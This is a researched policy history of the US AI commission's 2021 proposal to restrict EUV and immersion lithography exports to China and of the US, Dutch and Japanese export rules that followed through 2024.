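# The 2021 US AI commission proposal to restrict lithography machine exports to China

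## Choosing what to restrict in the March 2021 proposal

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that advised the US Congress and President, proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan refuse, as a rule, to license exports to China of two kinds of machine that print the finest patterns on computer chips. EUV machines print with extreme ultraviolet light, and argon fluoride (ArF) immersion machines print with ultraviolet light of a longer wavelength through a film of water. The commission wanted to slow China's use of AI for military ends. It thought AI software was too widespread to control and hardware was a more promising target.

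Congress created the commission in the defence act for fiscal year 2019 to recommend ways of advancing AI to meet national security and defence needs, according to the preface of NSCAI's *Final Report*. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The Washington Times (2021) reported that members of Congress, the secretary of defense and the secretary of commerce chose the commissioners. The commissioners approved the final report unanimously and submitted it on 1 March, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). Schmidt, Work and colleagues presented it to two House subcommittees on 12 March in their *Joint Written Testimony* (2021).

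The proposal was not binding, because the Commerce Department writes the US export rules and the Dutch and Japanese governments decide what their own companies may ship.

### How the machines work

A factory builds a chip in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, the photoresist. A lithography machine then projects a shrunken image of a patterned plate, the photomask, onto the film. Developing the film leaves the pattern on the wafer, and other machines etch along it or add new material. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times.

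Optics limit how fine a single exposure can be:

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25 for a repeating pattern. So engineers can either widen the cone or shorten the wavelength. Immersion machines widen the cone by putting water between the lens and the wafer. They use the same 193 nm light as the older "dry" ArF machines, but the water raises the aperture from about 0.93 to 1.35, which lowers the resolution limit from about 52 nm to 36 nm. EUV machines shorten the wavelength to 13.5 nm, which gives a limit of about 10 nm even with an aperture of only 0.33.

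Light of that wavelength is very hard to make and handle. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls for the commission, the State Department and the White House, described the process in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025). An EUV machine fires a laser 50,000 times a second at falling droplets of molten tin, turns them into plasma, and reflects the resulting light off near-perfect mirrors in a vacuum. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts and costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

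Chipmakers name their generations of technology, or nodes, in nanometres (28 nm, 16 nm, 7 nm, 5 nm), but the labels no longer match any measurement on the chip. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021), a paper by Saif Khan for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explained that a new node packs in roughly twice as many transistors as the one before. Chips at 28 nm and below require immersion or EUV machines, and mass production at 5 nm requires EUV. Immersion machines can print finer features than their 36 nm limit suggests, because a factory can expose one layer several times (multi-patterning). The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC first made its 7 nm chips this way.

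The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and ASML and Japan's Nikon are the only makers of immersion machines. No US company makes either. In China, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment had reportedly developed a 90 nm dry machine and was planning an immersion machine for 28 nm chips. Khan expected the immersion machine to process wafers at less than a third of the speed of the leading models. CSET estimated that China would need at least a decade to build a commercial EUV machine, and might never succeed.

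### What was already off limits

The first Trump administration had mostly restricted named companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. In 2018 the Commerce Department put the Chinese chipmaker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that may receive US-controlled goods only under licence. In 2020 it added SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. McGuire says the 2018 listing nearly put Fujian Jinhua out of business and the 2020 listing held back SMIC's technology, though he is arguing for tighter controls and helped make them.

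Other Chinese buyers could still get a lot of chipmaking equipment. The United States required licences to sell some types to anyone in China, but officials judged applications case by case and approved most of them, according to CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*.

EUV machines were the exception. After heavy US pressure in 2019, the Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship them to China lapse. McGuire describes this as an agreement not to export them to any entity in China, but it looked less final at the time. The commission noted that SMIC's contract for a machine had expired before delivery and that the Netherlands had not said whether it would approve later sales. So in early 2021, China was blocked from buying the industry's most important machine only because the export licence had not been renewed, and immersion machines were still on sale.

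### What the commission asked for

In its *Blueprint for Action* for Chapter 14 of the final report, which covers technology protection, NSCAI asked the Departments of State and Commerce to align US, Dutch and Japanese export policy on high-end chipmaking equipment, "particularly" EUV and immersion machines. All three countries would adopt a policy of "presumptive denial", more often called a presumption of denial, for exports of such equipment to China. Officials would refuse an application unless they found a special reason to grant it. This mattered because a licence requirement does little if officials usually approve applications, as Khan had pointed out two months earlier.

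The policy was also to cover specialised parts for EUV machines: resist processing tools, light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers. This would make it harder for a Chinese company to build its own EUV machine. ASML buys its mirrors from Carl Zeiss and its lasers from TRUMPF, both German companies. Khan had therefore named Germany among the countries that should control these parts, but the commission's three-country formula left it out.

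Under the proposal, the United States could also consider restricting more types of equipment. That would depend on whether the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to the lithography controls, and on how well the State and Commerce Departments found existing US controls had worked on China's chip industry. The proposal gave the example of atomic layer etching tools, which remove material from a wafer a layer of atoms at a time. Restricting them would need Japanese and British cooperation.

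The commission also drafted an executive order for the President to sign. Section 7 gave the secretary of state 180 days to host senior officials from Japan and the Netherlands, plus other producing countries "if deemed appropriate". Within 60 days of that meeting, the secretary would report to the President on whether the allies were exporting such equipment to China, what each would have to change in its own rules, and how willing it was to do so. Section 7 would have produced this report within about eight months of signature, but it would not have stopped any sales.

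The commission favored going directly to governments because the Wassenaar Arrangement, the usual forum for aligning such controls, works by consensus among 42 states, including Russia, and cannot bind its members. NSCAI's January *Draft Final Report* (2021) noted that Wassenaar already listed lithography equipment able to print features of 45 nm or below, but that the listing was not legally binding. Many allies also lacked the legal power to impose controls on their own, so the commission wanted the State and Commerce Departments to press them to pass the necessary laws.

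### Why machines rather than chips or software

The draft order contained a three-part test for any new export control on technology with both civilian and military uses:

- It must aim at a choke point, where it would hurt a competitor's military capabilities much more than it hurt US industry.
- It must have a clear strategic objective and take account of how long, and at what cost, the competitor could develop a substitute.
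- The United States must coordinate it with any key ally able to make the same product.

Lithography fits all of these conditions well. Two companies made the machines, China was years from being able to replace them, and the two governments that controlled their export were US allies. The last condition was essential because there were no American immersion machines for a US-only export ban to cover. AI algorithms do not qualify because they are widely available and in commercial use. The commission also rejected broad controls on general-purpose chips because too many countries could make them and the lost sales could leave the US chip industry worse off overall.

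The commission proposed a much milder measure than a ban for the most powerful AI chips. US companies selling them to China would have to certify that the buyers would not use them for designated human rights abuses, and report all sales to the Commerce Department quarterly. These controls were meant to keep US companies out of mass surveillance, and the commission conceded that they would not stop a determined adversary from getting the technology. The US rules of October 2022 went much further and restricted the chips themselves.

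The commission's stated goal was for the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in designing and making the most advanced chips. At the report's launch, Work said the United States had such a lead and warned that it could become a two-generation deficit if China absorbed Taiwan, according to an extract published by WestExec. The proposed restriction does not fit this goal very well. Khan put China's best production, a small volume at 14 nm, three generations behind the 5 nm frontier. A two-generation gap would have allowed China to make 10 nm chips in 2021 and better ones each time the frontier moved. The commission wanted to limit China's production at 16 nm and below because it considered those chips the most useful for advanced AI. This limit would not move with the frontier, and it was already stricter than a two-generation gap required.

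The commission did not expect controls to work alone. The order's first principle was that controls slow competitors down but do not stop them "in their tracks". In the January draft, NSCAI offered jet engines as the precedent, claiming that US controls had frustrated Chinese efforts to build a modern military engine for nearly 30 years. The commission wanted to use the time gained to invest at home. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's summary, *Final Recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI*, it asked for a 40 percent refundable tax credit for US chip manufacturing and at least $15 billion in subsidies for new factories. According to an endnote in the blueprint, the new American factories would buy equipment from allied companies, and those orders could make up for sales lost in China. This was the main thing the proposal offered the Dutch and Japanese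 governments, whose companies would bear the direct cost of the controls.

### Where the technical case came from

Khan and Flynn (April 2020) pointed to ASML's and Nikon's dominance in lithography and wrote that China, which made about 2 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment, could not replace essential imports if the United States and its allies restricted them. Khan's CSET paper of January 2021 built on this argument with a list of policy options, including a presumption of denial for export licenses for EUV and immersion machines.

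The commission had itself already called for stronger export controls and investment screening in its July 2020 recommendations, the law firm DLA Piper (2020) reported. By January 2021 its draft final report contained the lithography proposal with all its main elements: three countries, two kinds of machine, and presumptive denial of export licenses. Khan's paper dates from the same month, so it is unclear from the timing who took the core idea from whom. The commission more clearly relied on Khan for technical details. The final blueprint cites Khan's paper on which machines can make which nodes and for the atomic layer etching example, and it names light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers in the same order as the paper.

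Khan set out three ways to restrict chipmaking machines: lithography alone, other critical tools without lithography, or both together. Restricting lithography alone was simple. It needed only two partners, and a factory that cannot print a layer has no use for the tools that etch it. But Khan saw a risk that China would spend billions of dollars a year on that one technology and, if it succeeded, import everything else. Restricting both would make China's task far harder. It would also put American "skin in the game", because the United States would give up sales of its own tools while asking the Dutch and Japanese to give up theirs. The commission put lithography first and left the other tools for later, so its opening request fell mainly on other countries' companies. Khan noted, though, that US toolmakers would lose sales anyway, because Chinese factories would have no lithography machines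 to use with their tools. Khan also suggested exempting factories in China that belonged to US and allied companies, but the commission wrote only of exports "to China".

### Did the commission mean every immersion machine?

The blueprint's key sentence calls for controls on EUV equipment and on ArF immersion equipment, "which is capable of producing chips at the 16nm node and below". If the clause describes immersion machines in general, as its grammar suggests, the proposal covers them all. But in endnote 21 to that sentence, the commission wrote that immersion machines can mass-produce chips at 28 nm or below, "with more sophisticated ArF immersion equipment capable of nodes under 16nm". If only the more sophisticated models can get below 16 nm, the clause could limit the controls to those, and older immersion machines would stay on sale.

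Billions of dollars depend on which of these readings is chosen. Khan estimated what controls on chipmaking equipment would cover, and what they would cost suppliers, at different node thresholds. The figures include all equipment used in factories at those nodes, not just lithography machines, and the losses are combined two-year totals for US, Japanese and Dutch suppliers.

| Controls apply to chips at or below | Equipment that marks the threshold | China's equipment market, 2021 (projected) | Suppliers' lost gross margin |
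|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | Immersion machines predominant | $9.6 billion | $8.2 billion |
| 28 nm | Immersion machines required | $7.5 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 16 nm | Tools for new transistor structures | $1.1 billion | $920 million |
| 5 nm | EUV machines required | $0 | Minimal |

A ban on every immersion machine would have roughly the effect shown in the table's 28 nm row. A ban limited to what 16 nm production needs would cost about a seventh as much. The commission's wording was bound to cause trouble because the table's 16 nm and 28 nm nodes differ in the shape of the transistor, and the tools that make that shape are not lithography machines. Newer immersion machines also work well for older nodes. Restricting only some immersion machines therefore requires another measure, which the proposal lacks. The Dutch government later used overlay, which is how precisely a machine lines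 up one layer with the next.

The broad reading seems better. The recommendation's heading names immersion equipment without mentioning a node, and the commission also expected the controls to degrade China's "advanced trailing-edge" production, meaning chips some way behind the frontier. The draft executive order is even broader, since its stated purpose is presumptive denial for "semiconductor manufacturing equipment", with the two kinds of lithography machine given as examples. But the January draft justified the whole measure by chips at 16 nm and below, and an official who wanted a narrower rule could have cited that.

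The proposal also does little to restrict repairs. The commission expected the controls to hurt existing Chinese factories "by complicating equipment repairs", and its January draft said they would limit the factories' ability to "repair or replace" machines. Khan had made the same prediction but labelled it speculative. He wrote that it would come true only if governments also controlled the technical data that goes with the machines, since otherwise US, Japanese and Dutch companies could keep offering repairs. Chinese factories were also stockpiling equipment. The commission's lithography recommendation includes no controls on technical data or servicing, and the parts it lists are for EUV machines, which China did not have.

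### Reception in 2021

Reuters described the recommendation as an attempt to use "choke points" against China's chip industry, in a story The Financial Express published as *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*. A commission official told Reuters that China was promoting authoritarianism around the world and that "it boils down to semiconductors".

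The Dutch trade press immediately recognised what was new in the proposal. In the Bits&Chips article *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*, Paul van Gerven wrote that the American experts no longer considered a block on EUV machines enough and now wanted export controls on immersion machines as well. He took the broad reading of the proposal for granted. He also reported a general assumption that the Dutch had put ASML's EUV licence on hold indefinitely, so immersion machines were the part of the proposal that could still reduce ASML's existing sales.

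It was unclear whether anyone in Washington would act on the proposal. The lawyer Abdelhady thought the report might show how the government would approach export controls, if the commission had any influence on the Commerce Department's next steps. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the White House's June 2021 supply chain review favoured targeted export controls on chipmaking equipment and technology to protect the US lead in semiconductors.

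## Writing the US rules of October 2022

On 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of China in chips. For technologies as basic as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project*).

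The commission's own goal had been a two-generation lead. Sullivan gave his 2022 speech to its successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private non-profit that Eric Schmidt founded when the commission closed in October 2021. He began by recalling his talk at the commission's July 2021 summit, which had almost the same name as the 2022 event. In that earlier talk, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan (2021) wanted new technologies to "work for, not against, our democracies".

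The Commerce Department issued its new export rules three weeks later, on 7 October. In *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), the law firm Covington treated the speech as a preview of the rules.

### What the rules restricted

The department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, drew a line between advanced chip factories in China and all the others. A factory is advanced if it makes any of the following:

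- logic chips, which do the computing, at the 16 or 14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors (ones that stand up from the wafer instead of lying flat)
- DRAM, a computer's short-term memory, with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less
- NAND, its long-term storage, with 128 or more layers of memory cells

McGuire gave the NAND figure as 144 layers when he testified in 2025, but the 2022 text has 128.

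The bureau restricted equipment in several overlapping ways. One was a list of eleven types of machine that need a licence for any buyer in China. All eleven are deposition tools, which lay down very thin films, mostly of metals such as cobalt and tungsten that connect the transistors. Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran the bureau, said at an event at CNAS, a Washington think tank, that only US companies made them (*A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, transcript, 2022).

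The bureau set much stricter rules for advanced factories. An exporter needs a licence to send them any item covered by US export rules, however ordinary, if it knows the item will be used to develop or make chips there. Equipment suppliers also need a licence if they do not know what a factory makes. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, illustrates the effect with SMIC, which could no longer expect to get any US equipment for its 14 nm factories. SMIC could still buy general-purpose tools for its 28 nm factories, but not the eleven listed types.

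A similar restriction covers goods for building chipmaking equipment in China. Estevez said its purpose was to stop Chinese companies from copying the tools they could no longer buy.

The rules also require "US persons", meaning both individuals and companies, to get a licence before they ship, help to ship or service equipment for an advanced Chinese factory, even if the equipment is entirely foreign. The bureau relied on a legal power to stop Americans from supporting weapons of mass destruction, reasoning that advanced chips could contribute to such weapons. Allen and Goldston (2025) call this judgment novel in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*. Estevez said he wanted to reach the people making decisions and working on production lines, not "the billing clerk".

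The last major part of the rules restricted AI chips themselves. The bureau scored each chip as follows:

performance = bits per operation × trillions of operations per second

A chip needed a licence for China if it scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The restriction also applied to chips made abroad with US technology, so a Chinese company could not design such a chip and have TSMC make it in Taiwan. Nvidia kept selling China slightly weaker chips, and the bureau widened the limits in October 2023.

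The bureau adopted a presumption of denial for almost all of these licences. The exception was for factories in China owned by companies from the United States or a list of friendly countries, where it would judge applications case by case. Soon afterwards it gave Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers one-year authorisations to keep equipping their Chinese factories.

A presumption of denial works largely by discouraging companies from applying. The bureau expected the restrictions on supplying Chinese factories and toolmakers to produce only 25 extra applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the new controls on chips and computers. Estevez said his office approved nearer 67 percent of licences for China, not about 95 percent as commonly claimed, and that even the lower figure left out companies that never applied because they knew they would be refused.

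### What the rules did about EUV and immersion machines

The eleven listed tools do not include any lithography machines. EUV machines were already subject to licensing because they are on the Wassenaar list, which the United States applies. Immersion machines are not, because of the way the list calculates resolution. It tests machines against its 45 nm limit using the standard optical formula with k fixed at 0.35. For an immersion machine that gives:

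0.35 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35 ≈ 50 nm

The machine therefore misses the threshold by about 5 nm. The formula also does not account for multi-patterning. The October rules left immersion machines in a lower category of the US control list, which did not in itself require a licence for China. If an immersion machine fell under US export rules, its seller now needed a licence to send it to an advanced factory, but not to one known to make only older chips.

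That mattered little in practice, because ASML and Nikon ship their machines from the Netherlands and Japan. US rules reach foreign-made goods only if they contain enough controlled US parts or were made with certain US technology. In October 2022 the bureau extended the technology test, known as the foreign direct product rule, to AI chips, to goods for supercomputers and to goods for 28 named Chinese organisations. These were mostly supercomputer centres, universities, chip designers and AI companies, and did not include SMIC. The bureau did not extend the test to lithography machines for China's advanced factories in general.

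The rules' narrow scope was partly a choice. McGuire says the administration could have banned exports to China of any chipmaking equipment containing US technology, which would have covered nearly all such equipment in the world, but it preferred a narrower approach with allies. Estevez said the foreign direct product rule should be used judiciously, and that his office always considered whether foreign companies would respond by redesigning their products to avoid US parts. He also said he would not need the rule if allied governments adopted similar controls.

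The rules affected lithography indirectly in two ways. A US company needed a licence to supply parts to a Chinese company developing its own lithography machines. An American engineer working for ASML also needed a licence to service an immersion machine at an advanced Chinese factory, although a Dutch colleague did not.

Estevez wanted the allies to control tools "designed for 14 nanometers and below". He conceded that factories could make finer chips by using older tools repeatedly, though not at scale. Like the commission's wording, this threshold leaves it unclear which immersion machines to restrict.

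### How the rules compare with the proposal

| | Proposal, March 2021 | Rules, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over China | Two generations | As large as possible |
| Threshold | Chips at 16 nm and below | Logic chips at 16/14 nm and below, plus advanced memory |
| Machines named | EUV and immersion | Eleven types of deposition tool |
| Licensing policy | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial, except for US and allied-owned factories |
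| Allies | Align policies with the Netherlands and Japan | United States acts first |
| Servicing | No separate control | US persons need a licence at advanced factories |
| AI chips | Buyers certify their use, sellers report sales | Licence with presumption of denial |

The commission and the bureau both thought restricting equipment exports was the best way to hold back China's chip production, and both set the threshold for logic chips at about 16 nm. They also expected the US to spend money on its own chip industry. In August 2022, Biden had signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $52 billion for US chip manufacturing and research.

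The biggest difference in method is the order of steps. The commission put joint lithography controls first, while the bureau started with American tools and left lithography for negotiation. According to CSIS, the bureau chose this order because Chinese factories were buying equipment as fast as they could and because the administration wanted to show its allies that it would not ask them to bear costs it refused to bear itself. Estevez called the rules a "down payment" and said the allies had wanted to see that the United States had "skin in the game".

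The United States took a gamble by acting before its allies. The commission's test for new controls required coordination with any key ally able to make the same product. The controls on the eleven listed tools met that test because no ally made those tools. The much broader restriction on supplying advanced factories did not, because it also covered tools that compete with Japanese ones. CSIS estimated that China would probably have needed decades to replace the missing US equipment on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Estevez said in October that the rules had not surprised the allies and that he expected a deal soon.

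The bureau also moved faster than the commission had advised. NSCAI had wanted the department to consult outside technical experts from industry and academia before any proposed control on emerging technology took effect. Citing urgency, the bureau brought the equipment restrictions into force on the day it announced them and invited public comments until 12 December. Estevez said the rules were not a complete shock to industry and that many companies had already been working under similar restrictions.

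The commission had wanted only certification and reporting for AI chips, but the bureau refused most sales of the most powerful ones. The commission had also expected the department to keep updating its threshold, while the bureau did not plan to raise its limit as technology improved. When asked about this, Estevez said he expected to be "standing on that floor". A fixed limit covers more of the market as chips improve.

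### Did the proposal cause the rules?

The officials involved have given other explanations. Estevez presented the rules as part of a review of China policy that he had announced to Congress in July 2022. Sullivan pointed to that year's export controls on Russia, which he said had shown that such controls could wear down an adversary's military as well as prevent it from acquiring technology. McGuire says the Biden administration saw what the 2018 to 2020 restrictions had done to Chinese chipmakers and decided to expand them. He was asking a Republican-led subcommittee for tighter controls, so he had some reason to stress the success of the first Trump administration's measures. But he had also worked for the commission and could easily have credited it.

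The career of McGuire, a former member of the commission's staff, is good evidence that the commission's ideas reached the White House. From 2022 to 2024 he was deputy senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, where he coordinated policy on semiconductors and technology competition with China, according to Council on Foreign Relations' *Chris McGuire*. That job put him close to the rules, but it does not show what he contributed to them. Estevez said the work had been going on "for a while" by October 2022, so officials may have made some of the main choices before McGuire arrived.

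Other officials came from CSET, the think tank that published Khan's paper. Ben Buchanan was a senior fellow there before becoming a director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, according to CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director and a former commissioner, coordinated technology and national security policy at the White House from March 2021 until mid-2022. Because people like Matheny belonged to both groups, the commission's influence is hard to separate from CSET's.

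Some officials also advised on export controls under both Trump and Biden. Thomas Krueger did so at the National Security Council from 2020 to 2022, according to Just Security's *Thomas Krueger*. These officials already knew how the earlier restrictions had worked and did not need a commission to suggest more.

The rules resemble Khan's paper more than the commission's version of it. The bureau restricted American tools from the start and made an exception for factories owned by US and allied companies. Both ideas appear in Khan's paper, but the commission had left the first for later and omitted the second. Khan also linked the 16 nm threshold to new transistor structures, as the bureau did. This shared threshold doesn't prove that the bureau borrowed from Khan, because the industry's move to non-planar transistors made 16 nm an obvious choice.

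The proposal probably did not cause the October rules, although it helped make their general approach familiar in Washington. The rules left out its most distinctive element, a joint restriction on Dutch and Japanese lithography machines, and included a restriction on AI chips that the commission had not wanted. CSIS sees a closer connection, writing that the commission's recommendation "directly pertains" to both the logic of the rules and the talks with the allies that followed. The case for a connection is stronger for the talks, where the United States asked for much of what the commission had proposed.

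## Getting the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the machines

In late January 2023, less than four months after the US rules came out, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict exports of advanced lithography machines to China. None of the three governments published the terms. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word for it than "deal", because they still had details to settle.

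CSIS attributed the secrecy to fear of Chinese retaliation. Its sources confirmed that the understanding included limits on advanced lithography machines and a promise that Dutch and Japanese companies would not sell China substitutes for the tools that US companies could no longer supply. CSIS inferred that the limits probably covered EUV and immersion machines, partly because the commission had recommended restricting exactly those two. It also expected both governments to treat foreign-owned factories in China more leniently than Chinese ones, as the United States did, but the rules the two governments later published make no such distinction.

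In December 2022, Washington had also put Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's leading lithography company, on the Entity List. CSIS thought this had probably made the Dutch and Japanese more willing to agree, since a Chinese competitor would now find it harder to get the foreign parts it needed.

### Finding the legal power

The commission had warned that many allies could not impose export controls on items outside the multilateral lists. The Wassenaar list did not cover immersion machines, and Russia had made clear that it would veto any change. ASML believed the Dutch parliament would have to pass new laws.

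CSIS thought the Dutch cabinet could act without parliament. It pointed to Article 4 of the EU regulation on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), which lets a member state require licences for unlisted goods that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. CSIS believed the United States had stressed China's nuclear weapons programme in the October 2022 rules partly to remind the Dutch of this power.

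The Dutch government used Article 9, not the article CSIS had cited. Article 9 allows national controls on unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. An existing Dutch decree gives that power to the trade minister, according to a government letter to parliament in Officiële bekendmakingen, the official publications service. CSIS was right about parliament, since the minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, needed only to sign a ministerial regulation, which she did on 23 June 2023. In the letter, the government added that other EU countries could copy the Dutch list but might not do so soon, because few of them had any such equipment.

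Japan could restrict the machines even more easily, because its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act already required licences for listed goods and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) set their technical specifications by ordinance. METI published a draft amendment on 31 March 2023, invited comments, and issued the final version on 23 May.

The Netherlands and Japan, the two allies that mattered most, already had the export control powers the commission feared they might lack. It was harder to persuade them to use those powers to restrict their own companies' sales.

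### What the two governments restricted

*Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), the Dutch rule, appeared in the government gazette on 30 June 2023 and took effect on 1 September. It covers the more precise immersion machines, three kinds of deposition equipment, pellicles (the thin covers that protect EUV photomasks), and the machines that make pellicles. It also covers specially designed parts, software and technology for this equipment, whereas the commission had asked for controls on parts only for EUV machines.

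Exporters need a licence to send these goods from the Netherlands to a destination outside the EU. They apply through customs and name the buyer, the end user and the final destination. The minister can attach conditions to a licence, and can withdraw it for reasons of foreign or security policy. The government expected 24 applications at first and then 20 a year.

Japan's rule took effect earlier, on 23 July 2023, and covers 23 types of equipment. CISTEC, the Japanese export control centre, summarised the draft rule in *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), which lists eleven types for deposition, four for lithography, three for cleaning, three for etching, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. The lithography types are immersion machines, EUV pellicles, equipment for making pellicles, and tools for EUV that coat wafers with photoresist and develop it. The commission had asked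 for controls on this last type, which it called resist processing tools.

CISTEC also compared the deposition tools on Japan's list with the eleven types on the US list of October 2022. One Japanese entry covered about 95 percent or more of the US list, which closed the gap that had worried US officials. The ten other Japanese entries covered tools that the US list did not include.

Neither rule names China. The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) describes the Dutch measure as "country-neutral", and ASML also needs a licence to send a listed machine to Taiwan or the United States. Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, told reporters that the Japanese rule applied to every destination and that Japan was not following the United States. But the headline of *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭*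 (2023), from the Japanese news agency Jiji Press, describes the rule as made with exports to China in mind.

Japan lets exporters use a simplified bulk licence for sales to 42 countries and regions, namely the other Wassenaar members except Russia, plus Taiwan and Singapore. Exporters need an individual licence for each sale to about 160 others, including China.

The commission wanted the US, Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt a presumption of denial for China. The published Dutch and Japanese rules contain no presumption either way. According to the Dutch explanatory note, the purpose is to check in advance who will use a machine and for what. Nishimura said the Japanese rule was not an embargo and that METI might approve a sale if it saw no risk of military use, which is nearly the opposite of the commission's policy.

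The governments may still apply a presumption of denial in private. CSIS had warned in early 2023 that the Dutch could move from case-by-case review to such a presumption without publishing the change. Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* called it "no secret" that Chinese applications for ASML's newest immersion machines were likely to fail. ASML said in its March 2023 *Statement regarding additional export controls* that it did not expect a material financial effect, based partly on its "expectation of the Dutch government's licensing policy".

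### How the tests separate one machine from another

The Dutch rule puts a machine using light of 193 nm or longer through two tests. The first is resolution, which must be 45 nm or finer for the machine to need a licence:

resolution = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Both kinds of ArF machine use 193 nm light, so only the aperture differs:

- immersion: 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 35.7 nm
- dry: 0.25 × 193 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 51.9 nm

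Of the two machines, only the immersion machine falls under the 45 nm limit. A better lens could not bring the dry machine under it, because reaching 45 nm with this light requires an aperture of at least 1.07, and the aperture of a lens working through air cannot exceed 1. In effect, the test identifies machines that use water between the lens and the wafer.

Wassenaar's version of the formula uses a constant of 0.35, which leaves immersion machines uncontrolled. The Dutch and Japanese governments brought them under control by changing the constant to 0.25.

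The second Dutch test is overlay, which is how precisely a machine lines up a new pattern with an existing one. Under the 2023 rule, a machine needed a licence only if its overlay error was 1.50 nm or less when it had printed both patterns. Overlay matters most in multi-patterning, where a factory prints one set of lines and then a second set in the gaps. If the second set lands slightly to one side, the space narrows on that side and widens on the other. An error of 1.5 nm narrows a planned 20 nm space by 7.5 percent, and an error of 2.4 nm narrows it by 12 percent. A factory using a machine with the larger error can still make fine patterns, but it should expect to lose more chips to defects.

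According to ASML's announcements, the company needed a Dutch licence for the NXT:2000i and later models from September 2023, so their overlay must be 1.50 nm or better. It did not need one for the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i until the Dutch government raised the limit to 2.40 nm a year later, so their overlay must be between 1.50 nm and 2.40 nm. The table gives the licence ASML needed to ship each kind of machine to China.

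| Machine | Overlay | From 1 September 2023 | After the US rule of October 2023 | From 7 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:2000i and later | 1.50 nm or less | Dutch | Dutch | Dutch |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | None | US, for advanced factories | Dutch |
| Any less precise immersion machine | Above 2.40 nm | None | None | None |
| Dry ArF machine | Any | None | None | None |

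Japan's 2023 rule tested only a machine's resolution, and the old and new wording in METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024) shows that Japan did not add an overlay test until September 2024. Until then, every Nikon immersion machine needed a licence, while ASML could still ship its older models freely. In effect, Japan chose the broad reading of the commission's proposal and the Netherlands chose the narrow one.

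### How the line moved

The Dutch restrictions were too narrow for the US government, according to a Reuters report that Bits&Chips cited in the summer of 2023. That October, the United States itself restricted exports of the older ASML models through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

A foreign-made machine usually falls under US export rules for China only if controlled US parts make up more than a quarter of its value. The bureau cut that threshold to zero for immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm if they were going to an advanced chip factory. ASML then needed the US government's permission to ship such a machine from the Netherlands if it contained even one controlled US part, although it could still supply Chinese factories that made only older chips.

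The bureau's zero threshold does not apply if the country exporting the machine has put it on its own control list. The Dutch government used this exemption in September 2024, when Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) extended the Dutch licence requirement to the same range of machines. ASML (2024) announced that it would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government for licences to export the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, and said it expected the change to "harmonize" licensing.

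The new trade minister, Reinette Klever, said she had acted "for reasons of security", according to *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2024). In the explanatory note, the government accepted that the older machines could also help make advanced chips with military uses. This was awkward, because it had given the same purpose for the 2023 rule, which left those machines out. The Dutch also got back a decision that the United States had been making about a Dutch company's exports. China's commerce ministry blamed American coercion, according to *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules* (van Gerven, 2024).

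Japan narrowed its rule, while the Netherlands broadened its own. From 8 September 2024, one day after the Dutch change, Japan required a licence only for immersion machines with an overlay of 2.4 nm or less. METI said it wanted a level playing field with other countries' controls. Both rules then used the upper limit the United States had set the year before.

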